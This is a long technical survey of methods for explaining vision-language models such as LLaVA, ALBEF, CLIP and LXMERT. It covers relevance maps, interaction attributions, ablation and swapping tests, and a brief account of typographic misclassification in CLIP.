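A generative model produces its answer one token at a time, so each token needs its own map. *LVLM-Interpret* (Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) adapts the 2021 method to LLaVA, a model that feeds image patches and words into a language model. It computes relevance for every generated token and displays it over the image.

Given a photograph of a garbage truck, LLaVA agreed that the door was open or that it was closed, depending on how the question was phrased. The relevance scores for "open" and "closed" were higher for the text than for the image. When Stan and colleagues changed the colour of a man's shirt in another picture, the answer changed too, and the image received the higher scores. The maps fit LLaVA's behaviour in both cases, but the altered questions and pictures are stronger evidence of which input the answers depended on.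 Stan and colleagues ran no deletion test on the adapted maps.

*H-POPE* (2024) applied the tool to LLaVA's hallucinations, which are claims about things that aren't in the picture. It produced one map per answer by averaging the maps for "yes", "no" and the name of the object or attribute in question.

Newer models often combine several image encoders and resolutions, which, as Xing and colleagues point out, makes methods based on gradients or attention hard to apply. *AnswerMap* avoids the model's internals altogether. It cuts the picture into, say, eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether what the query describes is present. The score of a cell is the product of two probabilities of "yes":

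$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\mathrm{row}}\,p_j^{\mathrm{col}}$$

Each cell's score is its row's score multiplied by its column's score, so if the model gives 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets 0.72. An eight-by-eight map takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for occlusion, which covers one cell at a time. This method fails when two separate objects match the query. With one cat at the top left and another at the bottom right, the empty cells at the top right and bottom left also get high scores.

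In *AnswerMap*'s deletion test, the authors greyed out the top eight of 64 cells and counted how many correct answers changed. This is the one direct comparison with the 2021 method among these later variants for generative models:

| Map | TextVQA, answers changed (%) | GQA, answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| occlusion | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| 2021 method | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| attention, best layer | 18.8 | 3.0 |
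| rollout | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| random region | 8.2 | 4.5 |

The 2021 method was far more likely than attention to find regions that mattered, even on Qwen3-VL, which is much newer than the models the method was made for. But Qwen3-VL handles image and text in one sequence, so the result applies to the method's self-attention rule and not to the co-attention rules that gave it its advantage on LXMERT. *AnswerMap*'s own lead over occlusion on TextVQA shrank to less than one point on three larger models.

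The maps also explain different things. The 2021 method traces one answer back through the network. *AnswerMap* puts new questions to the model about isolated strips, so its map shows where the model recognises relevant content. Only the deletion test connects the map to the original answer.

### Paths through written reasoning

Some generative models write out their reasoning before they answer, and evidence from the image can reach the answer through those words. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, an officer's cap contributed through words such as "wearing" and "badge". When they traced only direct links, the cap's best patch ranked 164th out of 176. Following the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding up all paths raised it to second.

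Yuan and colleagues' method, VTRACE, first builds a table $W$ of direct contributions between tokens, averaged over all layers. After rescaling the table to $\widehat{W}$, it sums paths of every length with one matrix inversion:

$$R=\gamma\widehat{W}+\gamma^2\widehat{W}^2+\dots=(I-\gamma\widehat{W})^{-1}-I$$

By default, $\gamma$ is 1. The sum is finite because each token can influence only later tokens. But averaging over layers discards their order, so the total can include a path that enters a token's position in layer 20 and leaves it in layer 3, even though information cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one.

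VTRACE is also designed to make the scores of words and regions comparable, which the 2021 method is not. Yuan and colleagues found that existing methods put few image patches near the top of a joint ranking, which is a reason for caution about the text scores in the garbage truck example. VTRACE masks the image, then the text, then both, and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls each time. Suppose the drops are 2, 5 and 8. Removing the image lowers the log-probability by 2 when the text is present and by 3 when it is already masked, so the image is credited with the average, 2.5, and the text with the remaining 5.5. VTRACE then rescales the patches' scores so that their total matches the image's share, which doesn't change how the patches rank against each other.

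VTRACE was tested on six sets of visual reasoning problems against seven other methods. Compared with the strongest of these in each case, it reduced the area under the deletion curve by an average of 9.3 per cent when only image patches were deleted and 18.0 per cent when both patches and words were deleted. Most of the benefit came from the indirect paths. Removing them raised the area for patches and words together from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the rescaling raised it only to 0.200.

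The model keeps its earlier reasoning throughout the test. If that text includes "the cap is blue", the model can predict later mentions of the colour without the picture, so a deletion may seem to do less harm than it would if the model had to start its reasoning again. The seven competing methods include rollout and a recent form of LRP but not the 2021 method, so it remains unknown whether VTRACE improves on that method.

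## Explaining why an image and a caption match: retrieval scores and CLIP

In retrieval, the output to explain is a matching score instead of an answer. Some models compute this score with layers in which words attend to the image, so the methods described so far also apply to them. In CLIP, words never attend to the image. Researchers can still make relevance maps for CLIP, but they need a different calculation to find which words correspond to which image patches.

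### Maps from a matching head

In *Align before Fuse*, Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) present ALBEF, which computes two scores for an image and a caption. One network encodes the image as patches, without an object detector, and another encodes the caption. The first score is the cosine between their output vectors, as in CLIP. Six more layers then use co-attention to add information from the patches to the word vectors. The second score is the probability that the image and caption belong together, which a small classifier called a matching head computes from the CLS vector.

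In a search, ALBEF ranks all images by the cosine and passes only the best candidates to the matching head. With 1,000 photographs and 5,000 captions, keeping 128 candidates per caption cuts the head's work from five million pairs to 640,000. On Flickr30k, the share of captions whose right photograph ranked in the top 1, 5 or 10, averaged over those three cutoffs, was 90.95 per cent with the cosine alone and 93.99 per cent after the head had re-ranked 128 candidates. A full explanation of such a search needs to cover both scores. If the right photograph missed the top 128, a map of the matching head can't show why, because the head never processed it.

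Li, Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights attention by the gradient of the score, to explain the matching head. They applied it to the co-attention weights in the third of the six joint layers. Each word has its own attention weights over the patches, so each word gets its own map. In their examples, the maps located attributes and relations as well as objects. *Multi-Grained Vision Language Pre-Training* (2021) presents similar maps for X-VLM, including ones for "pulling" and "holding". For a phrase such as "brown dog", it shows only the map for "dog", because Grad-CAM doesn't produce a single map for the whole phrase.

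The ALBEF maps also did well on RefCOCO+, a dataset of short descriptions that each pick out one thing in a photograph, such as "man with head down". Li, Selvaraju and colleagues trained ALBEF on the photographs and descriptions without showing it any boxes. In the test, a separate detector proposed boxes and the map decided which one to choose. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Source of the map | Validation set | Test set A | Test set B |
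|---|---|---|---|
| best earlier method | 34.29 | 36.91 | 33.56 |
| ALBEF, cosine | 51.58 | 60.09 | 40.19 |
| ALBEF, matching head | 58.46 | 65.89 | 46.25 |

The matching head's lead of about six points over the cosine may not come from the score alone. The researchers used self-attention in the image encoder's last layer for the cosine, but for the matching head they selected a layer that they describe as specialised in grounding, much as VisualBERT's best head was selected. The test also measures plausibility, not faithfulness. Still, the cosine's map found the right box about half the time on the validation set, even though no word attends to a patch in the part of the network that computes the cosine.

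### Tracing CLIP's score through two encoders

CLIP's only matching score is the cosine similarity between its image and text embeddings. Chefer and colleagues mentioned CLIP in 2021 but did not test their method on it. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) applied the method to CLIP. Both of CLIP's encoders use only self-attention, so the rules for co-attention aren't needed. The method computes the gradient of the cosine with respect to the attention weights in both encoders and applies the self-attention rule to each encoder separately. In the resulting relevance matrices, the class token's row gives the relevance of the image patches, and the closing token's row gives the relevance of the text tokens. If a word consists of several tokens, Paiss and colleagues use the highest of their scores.

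The formula for the gradient shows what the image map means. Let $u$ be the image's vector and $v$ the caption's, both scaled to length 1, so that the cosine is $s=\sum_k u_kv_k$. For an attention weight $A$ in the image encoder,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial A}=\sum_k v_k\,\frac{\partial u_k}{\partial A}$$

The caption enters this calculation only as $v$, a fixed list of numbers. The map therefore shows which patches moved the image's vector towards the caption's vector. Different captions usually give different maps, but two captions with the same vector would give the same map even if their words differed.

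For the caption "a black cat on a sofa", the image map may highlight the cat and the sofa, and the text map the words "cat" and "sofa". Neither map shows that CLIP matched the word "cat" to the patches containing the cat. A new map can be made for the text "a sofa", but it explains the score for that text rather than the score for the full caption, to which "sofa" may have contributed very little.

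Paiss and colleagues found that CLIP's score often depends on only some of the meaningful words in a caption. When they used an image editor guided by CLIP to produce "a person with purple hair", the editor also coloured the person's shirt and the background. They then changed the editor's objective to reward high relevance for "purple" and "hair", and the result matched the description better.

They also used relevance to improve image classification. A learned sequence of vectors placed around the class name can replace a hand-written template such as "a photo of a". With one training image per class, a version of CLIP with learned vectors classified 54.45 per cent of ImageNet's test images correctly. Rewarding relevance for the correct class name raised this to 58.13 per cent, but hand-written templates achieved 58.18 per cent without any training. The relevance scores for words seem to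 capture something that affects CLIP's results, but here they mainly recovered accuracy that the learned templates had lost.

The image maps warrant more doubt. According to *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), they often highlight the background instead of the object that the text names. This happened both in maps that compare the text's vector with the final vector at each patch position and in maps from gradient-based methods. For the first kind, the cause may be that CLIP's training compares the caption only with the vector for the whole image, so it doesn't directly train the patch vectors to resemble the text's.

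Sparse attention may be another problem for attention-based maps. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Grad-ECLIP* that CLIP's self-attention is typically extremely sparse, with most of the weight on a few tokens, so a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients will assign little relevance to most patches. Their method weights the patches' token vectors instead, but it still makes one map for the whole caption.

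### Why one derivative is not enough

A toy version of CLIP shows what such maps miss. Suppose its vectors have only two entries, and each encoder adds up what its tokens contribute. The cat patch contributes (1, 0) and the sofa patch (0, 1), so the image's vector is (1, 1). Text encoder A turns "cat" into (1, 0) and "sofa" into (0, 1), and text encoder B swaps the two. Both encoders give the caption the vector (1, 1), so the score, leaving out the scaling to length 1, is 2 in both cases.

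Removing any one of the four tokens lowers the score by 1, whichever text encoder we use. The usual relevance maps would therefore be identical, with a score of 1 for every patch and every word. But multiplying the contributions of a word and a patch gives different results for the two encoders:

| Word and patch | Encoder A | Encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| "cat" and the cat patch | 1 | 0 |
| "cat" and the sofa patch | 0 | 1 |
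| "sofa" and the cat patch | 0 | 1 |
| "sofa" and the sofa patch | 1 | 0 |

Real encoders don't simply add up contributions, so one needs derivatives to find out how each input affects the vectors. Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions*, write the score for an image $a$ and a text $b$ as

$$f(a,b)=\sum_k g_k(a)\,h_k(b)$$

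where $g$ is the image encoder and $h$ the text encoder. The derivative with respect to one image feature $a_i$ still contains $h_k(b)$, which depends on the whole caption. Taking a second derivative, with respect to a text feature $b_j$, gives

$$\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial a_i\,\partial b_j}=\sum_k\frac{\partial g_k}{\partial a_i}\,\frac{\partial h_k}{\partial b_j}$$

This product of the two encoders' derivatives belongs to one image feature and one text feature.

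A derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change, so Moeller and colleagues average each encoder's derivatives over 50 steps between an uninformative input and the real one. The image starts as a black picture, $r_a$, and the text as a row of padding tokens, $r_b$. If $J^a$ and $J^b$ are the averaged derivatives, the contribution of a pair of features is

$$A_{ij}=(a-r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}J^b_{kj}\Big)(b-r_b)_j$$

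Adding these values over all the features of a patch and a text token gives one number for the pair. With a table of these numbers, one can choose a word and see its patches, or choose part of the image and see its words.

Apart from a small numerical error, the contributions add up to a known quantity:

$$\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}=f(a,b)-f(r_a,b)-f(a,r_b)+f(r_a,r_b)$$

Suppose the real pair scores 0.30, the caption scores 0.05 with the black picture, the image scores 0.04 with the empty text, and the two empty inputs score 0.02 together. The contributions add up to 0.23. They explain the full score only if the other three scores are close to zero, an approximation Moeller and colleagues make.

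The averages can be computed separately for each encoder because neither receives the other's input. This would not work for ALBEF's matching head, where each word's vector depends on the image.

### How well the links hold up

Moeller and colleagues tested the method on about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO, in which the caption mentions an object that appears once in the picture. They checked whether the patch with the highest contribution for the object's name lay inside the hand-drawn box. They also ran a deletion test on the patches, leaving the caption intact and recording CLIP's score instead of accuracy. These are the results for OpenAI's CLIP:

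| Method | Highest patch in the right box (%) | Area under the deletion curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| second-order attributions | 79.0 | 16.33 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 21.04 |
| products of hidden vectors | 38.1 | 20.91 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 20.25 |
| products of final vectors | 21.4 | 23.97 |
| random order | | 20.47 |

Interaction-CAM is a simpler gradient method, and InteractionLIME fits a simple model to CLIP's scores for altered inputs. Interaction-CAM came second at finding the right box but did slightly worse than a random order in the deletion test, so its maps were more plausible than most but apparently no more faithful than chance. Only the second-order attributions did clearly better than chance on both tests.

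They also show links that count against a match. When a caption mentioned two different objects, the link between a word and its own object was positive in 97.1 per cent of cases, and the link to the other object was negative in 65.6 per cent. The cases where it was not negative may partly reflect objects that usually appear together. About half of the worst results, those with less than a fifth of the positive contributions inside the box, came from typical scenes such as bathrooms, offices and baseball fields.

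Removing patches produces unusual images, so Moeller and colleagues also tested captions with one object replaced by another. In 100 hand-checked COCO examples, the new caption lowered CLIP's score 95.2 per cent of the time, and the link between the changed word and the object's box weakened just as often. On automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89.1 per cent of cases but the link weakened in only 74.1 per cent, so the link was a less reliable guide there.

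The quality of the links depended heavily on the training data. For a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public collection of web images, the highest-scoring patch fell in the right box for 63.3 per cent of the COCO objects. This rose to 83.2 per cent after further training on COCO captions, without boxes. Before this further training, an average of 92 per cent of the positive contributions fell inside the box for sheep, but only 7 per cent for snowboards.

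The method shares a weakness with attention maps from late layers because, to save computation, Moeller and colleagues usually trace contributions back to a late hidden layer rather than to the original inputs. They warn that the attributions are not guaranteed to be faithful.

### Masking words and patches together

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, measure links without derivatives. They hide many random combinations of patches and words, record CLIP's score each time, and look for a simple formula that predicts the scores. If $M$ is the set of tokens left visible, the formula is

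$$\hat\nu(M)=e_0+\sum_{i\in M}e_i+\sum_{\{i,j\}\subseteq M}e_{ij}$$

Here $e_0$ is a constant, $e_i$ is the separate effect of token $i$, and $e_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having tokens $i$ and $j$ together. A pair can be two words, two patches, or a word and a patch.

Suppose CLIP's score is 0.30 when both the word "cat" and the image patch showing the cat are visible, 0.18 with only the word, 0.16 with only the patch and 0.15 with neither. The interaction between the word and the patch is 0.30 − 0.18 − 0.16 + 0.15 = 0.11. It may change depending on which other tokens are visible, so the method in effect averages it over random combinations of them. Game theorists would treat the tokens as players and the score as their joint payoff, and call this average a weighted Banzhaf interaction.

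The weighting depends on $p$, the probability of keeping each token. With $p=0.5$, every combination of tokens counts equally. With $p=0.7$, a picture keeps about 34 of its 49 patches on average, so it looks more like the images CLIP normally receives.

The fit requires many scores, but CLIP can produce them quickly because it encodes images and captions separately. For each explanation, Baniecki and colleagues encoded 1,024 masked images and 2,048 masked captions, then compared every image with every caption to get about 2.1 million scores. This shortcut made the model's computation about 20 times faster and the whole procedure about five times faster. The number of pairs is still a problem for larger inputs. An input with 196 image patches and 30 text tokens has 25,425 pairs, so the researchers suggest calculating interactions only for the tokens with the largest separate effects.

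For one test, they combined four ImageNet pictures into one image and wrote a text naming one to four of the objects. A link counts as correct if it is positive between a word and its own picture, or negative between a word and one of the other pictures. The result is the correct links' share of the total strength of all links, averaged over 500 inputs:

| Method | One object named | Four objects named |
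|---|---|---|
| 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| Banzhaf values of single tokens | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| second-order attributions of Moeller and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| weighted Banzhaf interactions, $p=0.7$ | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The single-token methods score low with four objects because their maps give a patch the same value for every word. A positive value is therefore right for one word and wrong for the other three, which alone gives a score of about 0.25.

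Moeller and colleagues' second-order attributions did best when the text named several objects, but they did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues deleted patches and words together in a test on 1,000 COCO inputs. Baniecki and colleagues think this is because the method considers only links between words and patches, and omits the separate effects of tokens and the links within the image or the caption. Moeller and colleagues' own test deleted parts of either the image or the caption, never both at once.

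Weighted Banzhaf interactions did best in the joint deletion test, but the test favors them because the method fits CLIP's scores for masked inputs, and the test measures how well it predicts which masked inputs score high or low. A $p$ of 0.7 worked better while at least half the input remained, and 0.3 worked better after that.

### Captions with the words in a different order

Even if CLIP links words to the right patches, it may not have understood the caption. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul et al., 2022) shows that models such as CLIP often treat a caption as a bag of words, a representation that records which words a text contains but not their order. For a photograph of a black cat on a white sofa, such a model would give "a white cat on a black sofa" about the same score as the correct caption.

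A map of the links could look sensible even for a wrong caption, because each link could connect a word to something it describes. If a caption swapped the colors of a black cat and a white sofa, the map might still link "black" to the patches of the cat, "white" to those of the sofa, and each noun to its own object. To show that CLIP had detected the error, an explanation would have to include at least three tokens at once, such as "black", "sofa" and a patch of the sofa. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only pairs of tokens.

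The captions with one object replaced can't reveal this problem either, because replacing "cat" with "dog" changes which words the caption contains, and even a true bag-of-words model could detect that.

Paiss and colleagues give a similar explanation for why images generated with CLIP's guidance tend to ignore instructions about position. They argue that CLIP's training puts more weight on whether the same things appear in the image and the text than on whether they are in the right places.

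More recently, *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) attributed this behaviour to the comparison between image and text, not to either one alone. The two cat captions may therefore have different vectors whose cosines with the image's vector are nearly the same. If so, a map made from the cosine would miss information that the text encoder had retained.

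### Written labels

CLIP also responds to writing in pictures. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined what they called typographic attacks, in which someone adds words to an image to make the model misclassify it. With "iPod" written eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, CLIP assigned 95.5 per cent to "iPod" and 0.2 per cent to "meerkat". The Decoder reported that a single handwritten note made CLIP classify an apple as an iPod. The researchers used a version of CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, so the figures may not apply to the transformer version.

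The percentages depend on the list of candidate texts, because CLIP only ranks the ones it receives. "An apple with a note that says iPod" describes the picture better than "an iPod", but CLIP can't choose it unless it is on the list.

Text in an image can make even a faithful map hard to interpret. If the map for "coffee" highlights a jar with "coffee" on its label, CLIP may be responding to the jar, the word or both. A large patch may contain both the object and the text. In the apple picture, by contrast, a faithful map might highlight the note but not the apple.

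In 2025, Baniecki and colleagues studied a picture with a caption about a doll hanging between two parking meters. The strongest interaction was between "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar". The high score was right, but the model had apparently reached it partly because the two words are spelled similarly. A map for the whole caption could have highlighted the same patch without showing that "doll" was the word responsible. One could measure how much the writing in the picture contributed by covering it and recomputing the score.

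## Removing the image or the text from five pretrained models

Researchers can test how much a model relies on the image or the text by removing part of the input and recomputing the output, without attention weights or a relevance map. In *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021) tested five models this way and called the method cross-modal input ablation. The models relied on the image when they predicted missing words, but hardly used the text when they predicted missing parts of the image. In *Perceptual Score*, Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021) found that several question-answering models, including LXMERT, relied more on the text than on the image. The tests differ in almost every respect, so the two results do not necessarily contradict each other.

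### One training recipe

Frank and colleagues tested LXMERT, ViLBERT, VisualBERT, UNITER and VL-BERT. VL-BERT is a single-stream model that adds a representation of the whole image to every word.

The published versions of these models differ in training data as well as design. Frank and colleagues therefore used versions that Bugliarello and Elliott had trained with two colleagues for *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020). All five started from BERT's weights and were trained for ten passes on the same 2.77 million captioned web images, with 36 boxes per image. They learned to fill gaps in captions, spot swapped captions and classify hidden image regions.

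The results may not apply to the original models, especially LXMERT. Its developers had trained it for twenty epochs, and with the shared training recipe it scored lowest on question answering, at 67.1 per cent compared with 68.2 to 68.8 for the others. For the ablation tests, Frank and colleagues used the models after pre-training, before training them to answer questions, and averaged the results over ten training runs of each model.

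The test data were 14,433 phrases and their hand-drawn boxes, from the 1,000 validation images of Flickr30k Entities.

### Predicting words without the image

In the first test, Frank and colleagues would hide "a black cat" in the caption "A black cat lies on a sofa" and have the model predict the phrase with the whole image, without the region containing the cat, and without any of the image. To remove a box, they replaced its description with the average over the test data. An average box is a fairly normal input that contains no information about the particular picture, although 36 identical averages are still unusual.

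They measured the loss in bits:

$$L=-\sum_{i\in m}\log_2 P(w_i\mid \text{visible words},\ \text{boxes})$$

Here $m$ is the set of hidden tokens. A token adds 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, and 3 bits if the probability is one eighth.

All five models did best with the full image, worse without the matching region, and worst without any of the image. Removing the whole image raised the loss by up to 25 per cent, with the largest effect on ViLBERT and the smallest on VisualBERT.

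Frank and colleagues also tested BERT, which receives only text. Its loss was 7.44 bits, but further training on the captions alone reduced it to 5.39. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 174 and 1 in 42 for the hidden words, so learning how people word captions made a large difference. The five models had losses below 5.39 bits with the image, which shows that the image helped, but above 5.39 bits without it. The 25 per cent rise therefore overstates what the image contributed, because part of it reflects how poorly these models predicted the hidden words from text alone.

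### Boxes that still show the object

Removing the matching region did much less harm than removing the whole image. This was unexpected, since losing the cat's box should do the most harm to a model that links "cat" to that box. But an overlapping box may still have shown the cat, as in the deletion tests.

Frank and colleagues had tried to prevent this by removing every box that covered at least half of the target. If $b_t$ is the target's box and $b$ is another box, the share of the target that $b$ covers is

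$$\mathrm{IoT}=\frac{|b_t\cap b|}{|b_t|}$$

where the bars stand for area. This catches large boxes that the usual measure of overlap misses. If the target is the cat's head, a box around the whole cat covers all of it and has to go. However, if the target is the whole cat, a box around its head may cover too little of it to be removed, and the model can easily recognise a cat from its head.

They therefore repeated the test with other thresholds. The models did worse when boxes that covered a smaller part of the target were also removed. At the lower thresholds, removing these boxes hurt performance more than the further step of removing the rest of the image. This suggests that the effect in the first test was small partly because the remaining boxes still showed some of the target. However, the lower thresholds probably exaggerate the object's importance, because they also remove boxes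 that mostly show something else, such as the sofa under the cat.

### Predicting regions without the text

The second test reverses the roles of image and text. Frank and colleagues hid a region and the boxes overlapping it by setting their numerical descriptions to zero, then had the model predict what the region showed. The model received the complete text, the text without the matching phrase, or only mask tokens.

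The model's prediction is a probability for each of 1,601 object classes. Frank and colleagues compared it with the probabilities from the object detector, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D=\sum_c g_c\log\frac{g_c}{p_c}$$

Here $g_c$ is the detector's probability for class $c$ and $p_c$ is the model's. The divergence is zero if they agree on every class.

Hiding the phrase raised the divergence by 0.5 to 3 per cent, and hiding all the text raised it by 1 to 10 per cent. The differences were statistically significant but tiny. LXMERT was the least affected and ViLBERT the most. Frank and colleagues suggest that LXMERT can solve the task without text because it has five image-only layers, which ViLBERT lacks.

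A percentage rise in this divergence isn't directly comparable with one in the loss for words. But Frank and colleagues also trained a UNITER model to predict only the detector's most likely class, so they could use the same type of loss as for words. That loss rose by 1 per cent without the phrase and 4 per cent without any text, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

### Noisy labels

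Frank and colleagues looked for the cause in how the models were trained. They started from random weights instead of BERT's, taught the model to classify regions before it saw any text, and changed how many overlapping boxes they hid during training. None of these changes made the models use the text more. The last result contradicts Lu and colleagues, who suggested in 2020 that hiding overlapping boxes forces a model to rely more on language.

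The detector's labels seemed more likely to be at fault. In 10,159 of the phrases, the noun was also the name of a detector class. The detector's first choice matched the noun in only 38 per cent of these cases, and its first five choices included the noun in 64 per cent. Many errors confused one type of person with another. If a caption mentions a boy but the detector labels him a man, training penalises a model for following the caption. Frank and colleagues suspect that the models learned from such labels that text was of little use for this task.

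Frank and colleagues then scored the predictions against the nouns in the captions instead of the detector's labels, and separately examined the cases where the nouns and labels agreed. Most models still barely used the text, even though the complete caption named the correct class, as one would expect if they had learned to ignore the text during training. However, Frank and colleagues didn't train a model on clean labels, so their explanation remains a conjecture.

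Noise is probably only part of the explanation. Even when the detector mistakes a boy for a man, the word "boy" in the caption makes "man" a better guess than "sofa". The captions may also have contributed. They came from web pages and were only loosely related to the images, so a randomly hidden box would often have contained something the caption didn't mention.

Text can have a much stronger effect on image tokens in newer models. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) gave two generative models, Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL3, a question followed by a picture of coloured shapes. In the middle and late layers, a simple classifier could tell from a shape's image tokens whether the question was about that shape. The classifier did no better than chance when the text only described the shapes or was missing.

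Song and colleagues also extracted the typical difference between the tokens of shapes that a question was about and the tokens of other shapes. Adding this difference to the tokens of a blue cross, for example, could make the model count the cross when asked for the number of green shapes. Such changes altered about 60 per cent of the correct answers to counting questions and nearly all the correct answers in two other tasks. The text had therefore changed the image tokens in a way that affected the answers. This shows that weak influence from text to image is not a general property of transformers, though it doesn't overturn the 2021 result, which concerned older models and a different task.

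### Hidden verbs

Frank and colleagues had hidden noun phrases. Beňová, Košecká and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Image-Text Matching*, hid verbs, using retrained versions of ViLBERT, LXMERT, UNITER and VisualBERT. They called the method guided masking. In a caption such as "A girl sitting on grass", they hid "sitting" and counted the prediction as correct if the verb was among the model's five most likely words, in any grammatical form. They then removed the region showing the subject, along with every box that overlapped it, and finally the whole image. These are the percentages of correct predictions for 11,571 captions from SVO-Probes, a dataset for testing subjects, verbs and objects:

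| Input | ViLBERT | LXMERT | UNITER | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| full image | 73.9 | 74.6 | 74.4 | 74.3 |
| subject's region removed | 71.5 | 71.6 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| whole image removed | 62.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 | 59.9 |

BERT, without further training on captions, scored 36.1 per cent.

Beňová and colleagues conclude that the models understand verbs better than earlier work had suggested. In 2021, Hendricks and Nematzadeh had found that a similar model was poor at telling correct captions from ones with a wrong verb. When Beňová and colleagues repeated that test, ViLBERT accepted 95.4 per cent of the correct captions but rejected only 20.9 per cent of the wrong ones. Removing the whole image raised its overall accuracy from 46.3 to 65.2 per cent, because the model then rejected almost every caption, and about two thirds of the captions were wrong. Overall accuracy on that test is therefore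 a poor measure of how well a model understands verbs.

But the hidden-verb test has problems too. Even without an image, the models scored at least 23 percentage points above BERT, and adding the image raised their scores by only 11 to 15 points. Much of their success probably came from training on captions, especially as the test's combinations of subject, verb and object came from the same collection as their training data. A BERT trained on captions, like the one Frank and colleagues used, would have been a fairer baseline. The test is also lenient, because a model that lists both "walking" and "running" among its five guesses passes even if it can't distinguish which one the picture shows.

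Removing the subject's region lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. One reason may be that Beňová and colleagues located the subject using the detector's labels. Frank and colleagues found those labels unreliable, so the procedure must sometimes have removed the wrong region.

The image mattered less when the captions gave more context. On longer captions from COCO, the models predicted about 80 to 81 per cent of the verbs with the image and 73 to 76 per cent without it, while BERT predicted 58.5 per cent.

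*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave generative models a similar task. In one example, the text reads "Some women are playing __ on the beach", and the picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball. Fang and colleagues studied cases where the model guessed the wrong word from the text alone, such as "volleyball", and kept that guess when it received the picture.

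An ablation test would show that the image had no effect on the chosen word in these cases. Yet the models often had the relevant information. When asked directly whether the women were playing soccer and the men volleyball, they correctly answered "yes" 74 to 89 per cent of the time. When asked whether the women were playing volleyball or the men soccer, they correctly answered "no" only 16 to 30 per cent of the time. Part of this difference may reflect a tendency to say yes.

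### Swapping in another image or question

Gat and colleagues studied models that had already learned to answer questions. Instead of removing the image, they replaced it with one from a randomly chosen sample and left the question unchanged. The Perceptual Score for the image is the resulting fall in accuracy:

$$P_V=\mathrm{Acc}(v,q)-\mathbb{E}_{v'}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(v',q)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the original image, $q$ is the question, and $\mathbb{E}_{v'}$ averages over random replacement images $v'$. If a model answers the question about the cat's colour correctly with the original photograph and with two of five random ones, its image score for that question is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The question score, $P_Q$, is calculated the same way, but by replacing the question and keeping the image.

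These are the results for LXMERT on VQA v2, in per cent, with the scores in percentage points:

| Type of question | Accuracy | Accuracy with another image | Image score | Accuracy with another question | Question score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 68.97 | 36.46 | 32.51 | 27.41 | 41.56 |
| yes or no | 85.30 | 64.58 | 20.72 | 63.84 | 21.46 |
| number | 52.73 | 14.55 | 38.18 | 13.04 | 39.69 |
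| other | 60.86 | 16.81 | 44.05 | 3.47 | 57.39 |

Overall, LXMERT lost more accuracy when it received the wrong question than when it received the wrong image. On yes/no questions, always giving the more common answer would be right 49.49 per cent of the time. LXMERT's accuracy was only about 36 points above that baseline, and the wrong image removed more than half of those points. Gat and colleagues' interpretation of the low scores on yes/no questions as a sign that models mostly ignore the image therefore seems too strong.

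Gat and colleagues also offer two ways to rescale the score. One divides it by the model's accuracy, because a weak model has fewer correct answers to lose. For LXMERT, this gives 47.2 per cent for the image and 60.3 per cent for the question. The other divides it by the difference between a perfect model's accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, which gives almost the same values.

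Comparing raw drops in accuracy can be misleading when models differ in ability. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on Multimodal Chemistry Olympiad Exams* (2025), removing the question lowered accuracy less for small models than for strong ones. The paper attributes this to the small models' reliance on superficial cues, but their accuracy may also have fallen less because it was lower to begin with.

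A weakness of swapping is that a random replacement sometimes comes from a sample with the same answer, such as a photograph of another black cat. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that same-answer and different-answer replacements move the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out.

### How both results can hold

Frank and colleagues never compared how much the image and the text mattered for the same prediction. When a model had to predict "a black cat", it always had the rest of the caption. The test therefore shows that the image added something to those words, but not that it mattered more than they did. Gat and colleagues did make this comparison, but for answers to questions.

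The question determines what kind of answer can be right. If "What is the man holding?" replaces "What colour is the cat?", the model will almost never answer "black", but with the right question and the wrong photograph, it will at least name a colour. This probably explains why most of the difference between LXMERT's two scores came from questions in the "other" category. The two scores were nearly the same for yes/no questions, where a wrong question can still produce the right answer by chance.

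The interventions differ as well. An average image contains no information about the cat, but a photograph of a white cat contains misleading information. If LXMERT then answers "white", it has used the image, and its accuracy falls for that reason. However, this difference alone can't account for the disagreement. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, report that LXMERT answered 31 per cent of VQA questions correctly with the image deleted and only 8 per cent with the text deleted. Deleting the inputs therefore pointed in the same direction as swapping them. (This is Anette Frank, while Stella Frank led the 2021 study.)

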